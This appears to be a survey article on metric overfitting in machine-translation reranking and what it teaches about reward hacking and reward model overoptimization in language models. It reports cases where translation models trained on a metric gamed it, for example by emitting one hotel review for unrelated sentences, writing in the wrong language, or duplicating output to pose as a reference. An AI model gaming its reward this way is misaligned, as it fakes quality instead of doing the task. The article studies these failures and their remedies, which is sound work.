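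Keeping a single pattern has a simpler interpretation. Write *m*<sub>ij</sub> for the standardised score of candidate *i* against reference *j*, and *v*<sub>j</sub> for the number that the strongest pattern gives to column *j*, with signs chosen so that these numbers have a positive average. The candidates' averages in the new table are then proportional to

$$\sum_{j} v_j \, m_{ij}$$

This is MBR decoding with unequal weights for the references. A reference counts for more if its scores follow the main pattern closely.

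The method worked best with BLEURT as the selecting metric and 256 references. All the translations came from M2M100, a small translation model with 418 million parameters.

| Selection | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without MBR | 53.76 | 23.17 | 50.45 | 75.11 | 74.08 |
| Plain MBR | 61.12 | 21.79 | 50.36 | 77.15 | 75.31 |
| SVD-MBR, one pattern | 60.11 | 22.35 | 50.57 | 77.27 | 75.47 |
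| SVD-MBR, two patterns | 61.06 | 21.96 | 50.54 | 77.28 | 75.49 |
| SVD-MBR, three patterns | 61.10 | 21.91 | 50.49 | 77.16 | 75.31 |

With one pattern, BLEURT was 1.01 points lower than with plain MBR decoding, and BLEU was 0.56 points higher. This recovered about two-fifths of the BLEU that plain MBR decoding had lost relative to the baseline. The other metrics rose by less than a quarter of a point.

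Other selecting metrics gave weaker results. With COMET as the selecting metric and two patterns, COMET's own score rose by 0.17 and BLEU fell by 0.05. This may be a slightly better use of COMET, but it doesn't show less overfitting to it. With BLEU as the selecting metric, every score fell, whatever the number of patterns. For the source sentence "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?", plain MBR decoding with BLEU selected a correct German translation, while SVD-MBR selected one that repeats a noun, "Zölle oder Zölle".

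SVD may also bring only small gains. It mainly removes errors that affect particular pairs of candidate and reference, and averaging over 256 references already cancels most of those if they are independent. If a metric overrates a candidate because it reads well, whatever the reference, the extra points appear in every column of that candidate's row and form a strong pattern, which SVD keeps. The errors most likely to make translations worse, such as a preference for fluent mistranslations, could therefore easily survive.

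Soetedjo and colleagues didn't collect human ratings. They argue that automatic metrics are enough because their aim is to reduce overfitting, not to produce translations that people prefer. But BLEU measures quality unreliably, so the rise in BLEU doesn't establish that overfitting decreased.

The paper also states that larger candidate pools make overfitting worse, because they are more likely to contain a translation that scores well only because of the metric's quirks. Its main results don't test this, because they always use 256 candidates and vary only the number of references (4, 32 or 256). When BLEURT was the selection metric, increasing the number of references from 4 to 256 raised BLEURT from 59.19 to 61.12, and also raised BLEU from 20.52 to 21.79 and COMET from 76.34 to 77.15.

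Extra references make each candidate's average score more reliable, while extra candidates may well give selection more chances to pick one that the metric scores too high. Some of the early-stopping results from Chen and colleagues suggest this, but those too are scores from automatic metrics.

### Showing the metric a rival translation

Most metrics score each candidate alone, but a person choosing between translations would compare them. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) trained a QE version of COMET that also takes as input one or more other translations of the same source. The network that calculates the score also receives each other translation's vector, its difference from the candidate's vector, and the product of the two vectors.

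The metric was trained on about 600,000 human-rated translations from WMT competitions up to 2023 and tested on 11 language pairs from 2024. Ordinary COMET, trained in the same way, had a Kendall correlation of 0.079 with human scores. The correlation rose to 0.118 when the metric was also given a random rival translation, and to 0.127 when it was given the rival most similar to the candidate. More rivals helped further, but the benefit shrank beyond two.

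Rival translations helped most when the candidate was poor, and their own quality made little difference. Among the cases that improved most, Züfle and colleagues found candidates with wrong numbers, text copied from the source, needless explanations and refusals to translate. The rivals in these cases didn't contain the same errors, so Züfle and colleagues suspect that the metric used them like reference translations.

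This is promising for reranking, where rival translations are always available and wrong numbers are a known problem. Züfle and colleagues recommend the metric for reranking but didn't test it on that task. They also calculated the correlations over translations of all the sources together, which can overstate how well a metric reranks. And when all the candidates come from one model, they are more likely to share mistakes.

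Unfamiliar text could also be a problem. On biomedical translations, which were absent from the training data, giving the metric a competing translation lowered the correlation from 0.117 to 0.068. Heavy selection tends to find unusual candidates, so a reranking metric needs to work on text unlike its training data.

Llama 3.3, a large language model with 70 billion parameters, was more accurate than either version of COMET when prompted to score a single translation, reaching a correlation of 0.199. The correlation was 0.185 when the prompt also included a similar translation. Pairwise judging also gives a language model an alternative translation, but the extra translation didn't help here.

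### Drawing from the good translations instead of taking the top one

When translations with a rare flaw get the highest scores, always choosing the top scorer is risky, and one alternative is to select less strictly. In the invented example where 2% of candidates have such a flaw, taking the top scorer from a pool of 200 gave an average quality of −2.91. Picking at random from the pool's 20 highest scorers would give about 0.4, because on average only four of the 20 have the flaw. Taking the top scorer from a pool of five gives roughly the same quality.

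If the metric has only Gaussian errors, any rule that chooses by the score alone turns the same share of the score gain, ρ², into real quality. Selecting less strictly therefore lowers both gains without raising that share.

Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, in *QUEST*, developed a more elaborate form of random drawing, which produces a set of good and varied translations. It aims to draw each translation *y* of a source *x* with a probability that depends on its QE score *q*(*x*, *y*):

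$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A small β concentrates the draws on the highest scores, and a large β spreads them out. Nobody can score every possible translation, so the method moves through them step by step. It starts from one sampled translation, picks a random position in it, keeps the text before that position and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random. A higher QE score makes acceptance more likely, and a correction accounts for how readily the model would write each of the two endings. (This procedure is an instance of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.)

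The experiments used 128 such steps guided by CometKiwi-XL and scored the results with XCOMET-XL, for two 7-billion-parameter models and four translation directions. QUEST gave a better combination of quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of the eight settings. For German–English, the ordinary samples scored higher on XCOMET-XL, even though QUEST had higher CometKiwi-XL scores in every setting. Faria and colleagues suspect that the QE metric is less reliable on the longer passages in that test set.

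When the guiding metric rises but the judging metric doesn't, that looks like metric overfitting, so QUEST doesn't reliably prevent it. The gains in the other settings are uncertain too, because CometKiwi and XCOMET are related and probably share errors. The main comparison set QUEST against ordinary sampling rather than against picking the top-scoring translation, so it doesn't show whether random drawing overfits less than reranking. No human raters judged the outputs. QUEST took about six hours for 2,000 source texts, compared with one hour for ordinary sampling.

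### Ranking the remedies by human evidence

The table lists the remedies from the strongest human evidence to the weakest.

| Remedy | Human ratings of the selected translations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank over neural and lexical metrics | Six language pairs, strong translation model | Significantly better than greedy decoding overall |
| QE shortlist from several metrics, then MBR decoding | Four datasets, older translation models | Significantly better than beam search on three |
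| Metric that reads rival translations | None, only correlations with ratings of existing translations | Correlation rose on familiar text |
| SVD-MBR | None | Small gains on other metrics when BLEURT selects |
| QUEST | None | Gains on a related metric in six of eight settings |

Tuned reranking is worth considering alongside the QE shortlist, since it also did significantly better than beam search on three of the same four datasets. A theoretical argument supports averaging copies of one metric, but it favours combining metrics that differ more.

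The two remedies at the top of the table both require a candidate to do well on several metrics. The ensemble's result comes from pools of 128 candidates, whereas Tan and colleagues drew up to 1,024. A larger pool is more likely to contain a flawed candidate that most of the ensemble's metrics overrate, and averaging their ranks would not prevent it from being selected.

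## What the case teaches about reward models for language models

Developers of chatbots and other language models also use a learned score to choose outputs. The score comes from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate responses to a prompt. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* responses and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. Most terms from translation reranking have a direct counterpart in this setting.

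| Translation | Language models in general |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | Prompt |
| Selecting metric | Reward model |
| QE reranking | Best-of-*n* sampling |
| Judging metric | A second reward model, or a language model prompted to act as a judge |
| Expert ratings (MQM or ESA) | Human preferences, or a "gold" reward model in their place |
| Metric overfitting | Reward hacking, or reward model overoptimization |

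MBR decoding has no exact counterpart. The closest is majority voting, which outputs the most common answer among the samples, but it needs short answers that can match exactly.

The two kinds of scorer usually learn from different data. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, often under the Bradley–Terry model, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, use to train a reward model for translation. A response with reward *r*<sub>i</sub> then beats one with reward *r*<sub>j</sub> with probability

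$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every reward for one prompt leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards within a prompt matter. That suits selection, which also compares responses to one prompt. Most translation metrics instead learn from ratings of individual translations.

### Two fields with one problem

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job and that their developers rarely read each other's work. As a result, researchers in the two fields give different names to the same methods and repeat the same mistakes. To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and classified the works they cite by keywords. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other, while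 almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. Sorting by keyword is crude, but the gap is large. Gehrmann also notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human feedback, cites none of the older work on reinforcement learning for text generation and doesn't evaluate its reward model.

Gehrmann then ran an old translation metric on a benchmark for reward models. The translation part of RewardBench-M asks which of two translations people rated higher, and its hard subset contains the pairs whose human scores are closer. The metric was the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

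| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Random choice would score 50%. CometKiwi did best on translation into Chinese and nearly matched the better language model on translation into German, but it was 12 to 18 points behind GPT-4o on translation into English. The benchmark's creators had concluded that hard pairs need more sophisticated reward models. Gehrmann replies that suitable methods already exist, which the table supports only for translation out of English. The accuracies are all whole numbers, which suggests roughly 100 pairs per direction. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, and CometKiwi's lead on Chinese could be due to chance.

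Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge, because everyone would then optimise for the same few benchmarks. Reward models also have to reflect things that no translation metric measures, such as a company's rules on which requests its model should refuse.

### A gold reward model in place of human raters

The best-known measurements of this kind of overfitting for language models come from OpenAI's 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then selected responses with a proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. Gold scores required only computation, so they could do this for many pool sizes.

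They measured how far selection moves the model's outputs from where they started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each one. For best-of-*n* it takes only a short calculation. Let *u* be the probability that a random response scores below a given one. For a single draw, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner of *n* draws, it has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so

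$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If some responses tie, the true value is lower, so in general the formula gives an upper bound. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

| Candidates *n* | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 128 | 3.86 |
| 200 | 4.30 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 |

The distance grows slowly. Going from 200 candidates to 1,024 takes five times the computation and adds only 1.6 nats.

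With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain over a single draw followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at *n* = 5, the whole gain would be gone by about *n* = 68. If it came at *n* = 200, that would take about 80 million candidates.

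In the Gaussian model, the winner's score is about 1.3*d* standard deviations above average for both *n* = 5 and *n* = 200, so random error alone gives an almost straight line, like α*d*. The β*d*² term therefore measures damage that random error can't explain, such as damage from a flaw that raises the reward.

In the OpenAI study, larger language models gained less from selection than smaller ones, as strong translation models usually do. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both, so using a larger model didn't protect against overoptimization.

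Translation research has real human ratings, which this experiment lacks. The gold reward model is correct by definition, and the proxies differ from it only because they are smaller or were trained on too few labels. Translation metrics also inherit raters' biases and gaps in the rating data, and selection can exploit both. Translation researchers can compare many metrics from different developers, including lexical ones.

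What the translation studies lack is the curve, because their human ratings cover at most two pool sizes per method.

### Training on the score instead of selecting by it

A developer can also use the reward to train the language model by reinforcement learning, as Google did with GLEU. The OpenAI study found that, as KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning improved and then damaged the outputs more slowly than best-of-*n* did, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods.

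Training can move much further from the starting model than selection can, though. Selection can output only what the model produces, and the chance that *n* draws include a particular response is at most *n* times its probability. If that probability is one in a billion, a pool of 1,024 will contain the response about one time in a million. Training has no such limit, because each update makes high-reward responses more probable and the next samples come from the updated model.

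In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary translation models, then continued the training with one metric at a time as the reward. With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model began translating unrelated source sentences as the same clumsy praise for a hotel's location and staff. It produced one version of this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and another, with one letter capitalised differently, for 386 more. The text scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." During training, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score turned negative.

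The original training data contain many hotel reviews, which is probably why the model wrote one. Reranking would almost certainly never have revealed this flaw, because a hotel review is an extremely improbable translation of a news sentence.

The collapse depended on the metric and the language. Training with COMET on the same language pair raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but the model still produced translations. BLEURT worked well as a reward for translation into English. BLEURT scores peaked after 1,400 to 5,750 training steps for translation out of English but after only 100 to 550 for translation into English, so the into-English models may never have reached such a text.

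A newer metric led to a different failure. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used the QE version of MetricX-24 to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter language model for translation among about 100 languages. They illustrate the metric's weaknesses with an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that the model had to translate into Chinese. Scores here run from −25 to 0 (best).

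| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Chinese, with an added clause about focusing on training and competition | −2.05 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 |

All four count as nearly perfect. The repeated translation works because MetricX-24 can also take a reference translation, which follows the candidate in its input, so when a model writes its translation twice, the second copy serves as the reference. A small Qwen model learned to do this every time.

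Training with MetricX alone raised the share of LLaMAX's outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. Selection could have done similar damage. If each candidate independently had a 7.67% chance of being in the wrong language, about 92% of pools of 32 would contain at least one such candidate (1 − 0.9233<sup>32</sup>), and it would be selected if the metric always ranked it first. In practice, such outputs probably cluster in a few languages, and the metric wouldn't always rank them first. But the Icelandic sentence that came out in Chinese shows that selection can pick wrong-language outputs too.

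### When training worked

Other studies trained on a metric without any collapse. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared reinforcement learning with selection from 100 candidates. These are their English–German results on news:

| Method | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.45 |
| QE reranking with COMET-QE | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.46 |
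| Training with COMET-QE | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 35.96 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 47.9 | 88.0 | 76.5 | 33.58 |
| Training with COMET | 44.1 | 86.7 | 75.7 | 35.90 |

Training raised BLEU, while selection lowered it. The paper concludes that training improves all types of metric, neural and lexical, and that the reranking methods may overfit. But with COMET or COMET-QE as the reward, BLEURT didn't rise on any of the four datasets, and it fell slightly in six of the eight comparisons.

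Training also raised COMET-QE by only 2.7 points, compared with 11.8 for reranking, so it may have overfitted less only because it optimised the metric less. A fairer comparison would give reranking a smaller pool of candidates, just large enough to raise COMET-QE by the same 2.7 points. The study has no human ratings to show which method gave better translations.

Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, did collect human ratings. Their method combines selection with training:

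1. Take 8,000 source sentences. For each, generate 64 random samples and a greedy translation.
2. Score them all with CometKiwi. The best becomes the preferred translation *y*<sub>w</sub>, and a random one from those that score clearly lower becomes the rejected translation *y*<sub>l</sub>.
3. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

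4. Repeat with fresh sentences and samples from the updated model, for five rounds in all.

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred translation gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. This β is a different quantity from the β in the OpenAI curve.

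The model translates from English into 30 languages, but the training pairs covered only five. All three neural metrics improved for all 30 languages, and BLEU improved for all but Hindi. Professional translators marked errors in 100 segments each of Japanese and Lithuanian, neither of which was in the training pairs. The average MQM error score fell from 6.26 to 5.22 in Japanese (p = 0.012) and from 6.40 to 5.03 in Lithuanian (p = 0.001).

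So training on a QE metric can produce translations that people find better. The human evidence covers one metric, two languages and one model of 500 million parameters. That model had plenty of room for improvement, since its mistakes added up to more than one major error per segment. The training also changed what the model could reliably produce. In Latvian, another language outside the training pairs, it began to respell foreign names consistently, as Latvian requires, so that Carolyn Wilson became Karolīna Vilsona. The original model did this only occasionally, and selection could have chosen such a version only if the pool contained one.

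It isn't clear why training with CometKiwi improved this model while training with MetricX ruined LLaMAX, because the metrics, models and training methods all differed. The translation model presumably wrote in the wrong language less often than LLaMAX did, so training had less chance to reinforce that flaw. DPO may also have kept the model closer to its starting point, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that DPO and similar methods also make outputs worse as the model moves further from that point, often before one full pass through the data.

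Training on selected outputs can extend overfitting to the metric, as a system from the 2025 WMT competition shows. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 16 translations of each test paragraph and scored them with CometKiwi-XXL. They then trained Gemma-3-12B to give higher probability to translations with higher scores. They argue that exploiting the metric can't have raised the trained model's scores more than it raised those of the best of the 16, because the model learned from the same samples.

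But a trained model can score higher than the best of the 16. On English–Serbian, the trained model scored 75.3 on CometKiwi-XXL, compared with 72.6 for best-of-16. Training raised Gemma's score on the related CometKiwi-XL from 58.2 to 65.4 but lowered its score on COMET-22, which uses a human reference, from 74.1 to 67.7. A possible cause is a switch from one of Serbian's two alphabets to the other. COMET-22 rose for the other nine language pairs with scores for both versions of Gemma. Still, the Serbian result shows that a model can learn more from a metric's scores than how to copy the best candidates, and that what it learns may not be an improvement.

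### Where the comparison is weak

Translation is an unusually well-defined task. Its test sets come with human references, so a developer can check the selected translations against information that the metric did not use to select them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs has no reference answer to compare with the reply.

The source sentence also limits what a translation may contain. A response to an open question can vary in length, tone and content, which gives the model more ways to raise its reward without improving the response. Gehrmann's survey lists reward models and language-model judges that give higher scores to longer or more confident answers, or weigh style above content. Models trained on human preferences also learn to agree with the user. These flaws could make overfitting worse than in translation. But responses to an open question probably differ more in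 quality than 200 translations of one sentence do, so the same amount of scoring error would do less harm.

Human judgments of chatbot responses are also less uniform than judgments of translations. Professional translators can mostly agree that a wrong year is an error, even if their scores vary. Chatbot raters may disagree because they want different things, and an average of their preferences may suit none of them.

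In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically by comparing them with known solutions or running tests. Gehrmann points out that reward models matter less there. The experience from translation applies mainly to tasks where a learned score is the only practical way to judge answers.

### What carries over

A developer who uses a reward model should have people rate the outputs it selects, as the evaluations by Fernandes and colleagues and by Kovacs and colleagues showed for translation. Those outputs must be selected from a pool of the same size that the system will use. People can still miss errors in difficult material, and Gehrmann cites work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make a model's errors harder for people to detect.

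If a judge resembles the reward model used to select outputs, its approval is weak evidence that the outputs improved. Kovacs and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues showed this for translation metrics, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model tend to rise and fall together. Similarity between judges may be harder to see in general language models. Gehrmann had several models judge whether 7,793 summaries were faithful to their articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from different companies, agreed on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agree on 73%. Yet no language-model judge had a correlation above 0.50 with the human ratings, while a smaller model trained for the task reached 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 seem to share criteria that people don't fully share.

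Related judges can still be useful. COMET was trained on human ratings, as BLEURT was, yet it exposed the hotel reviews. However, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a flaw that all the metrics share.

Combining scorers that fail in different ways helps more than switching from one to another. The best evidence from human evaluation comes from Kovacs and colleagues' test of an ensemble of neural and lexical metrics. Combining metrics also works in training. When Yan and colleagues used the average of BLEURT and BERTScore, which compares words one by one, as the reward, the hotel reviews disappeared. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked. Liu and colleagues instead added checks for particular flaws. Their reward is −25 if a program detects that the translation is in the wrong language. Otherwise it is the MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which is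 high when most words in the source have a match in the translation and vice versa.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens (reference: 62) | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

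(spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages. It and XCOMET are averages for translation from a set of representative languages, and XCOMET gives the minimum score to output in the wrong language.)

After the language check removed one flaw, the model learned to exploit another by adding content. XCOMET was highest at that stage, although spBLEU was lower than before training. With word alignment, both scores were higher than before training. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, annotators preferred the final model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

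These checks work because a translation should be in a known language and cover the source's words. Few such rules exist for open-ended responses, and Liu and colleagues had to see the flaws before they could write the checks. A combined score can have weaknesses of its own. Raising the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25 lowered validation spBLEU from 19.71 to 16.66.

Finally, a reward model's accuracy should come from a test on the kind of candidates it will choose among. Li and colleagues trained one for subtitles by having it tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and it was right 99.5% of the time. They then used it to train the Qwen model. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's assessment of the translations improved at first and then got worse, and the model began to translate text that wasn't in the source. Telling two models' outputs apart had been easy,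 and it wasn't the skill that training needed. Li and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the reward model on the current model's outputs after each round. (GPT-4o was judging translations against its own, so its verdict is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.)

CometKiwi's measured accuracy depended heavily on the test. The 2022 version picked the better Chinese translation in 86% of the hard benchmark pairs, but it ordered only about 51% of the Chinese pairs correctly in the Amsterdam team's 2026 test. A reward model's test should also include a separate check of the responses with the highest rewards, because rare flaws hardly affect average accuracy.
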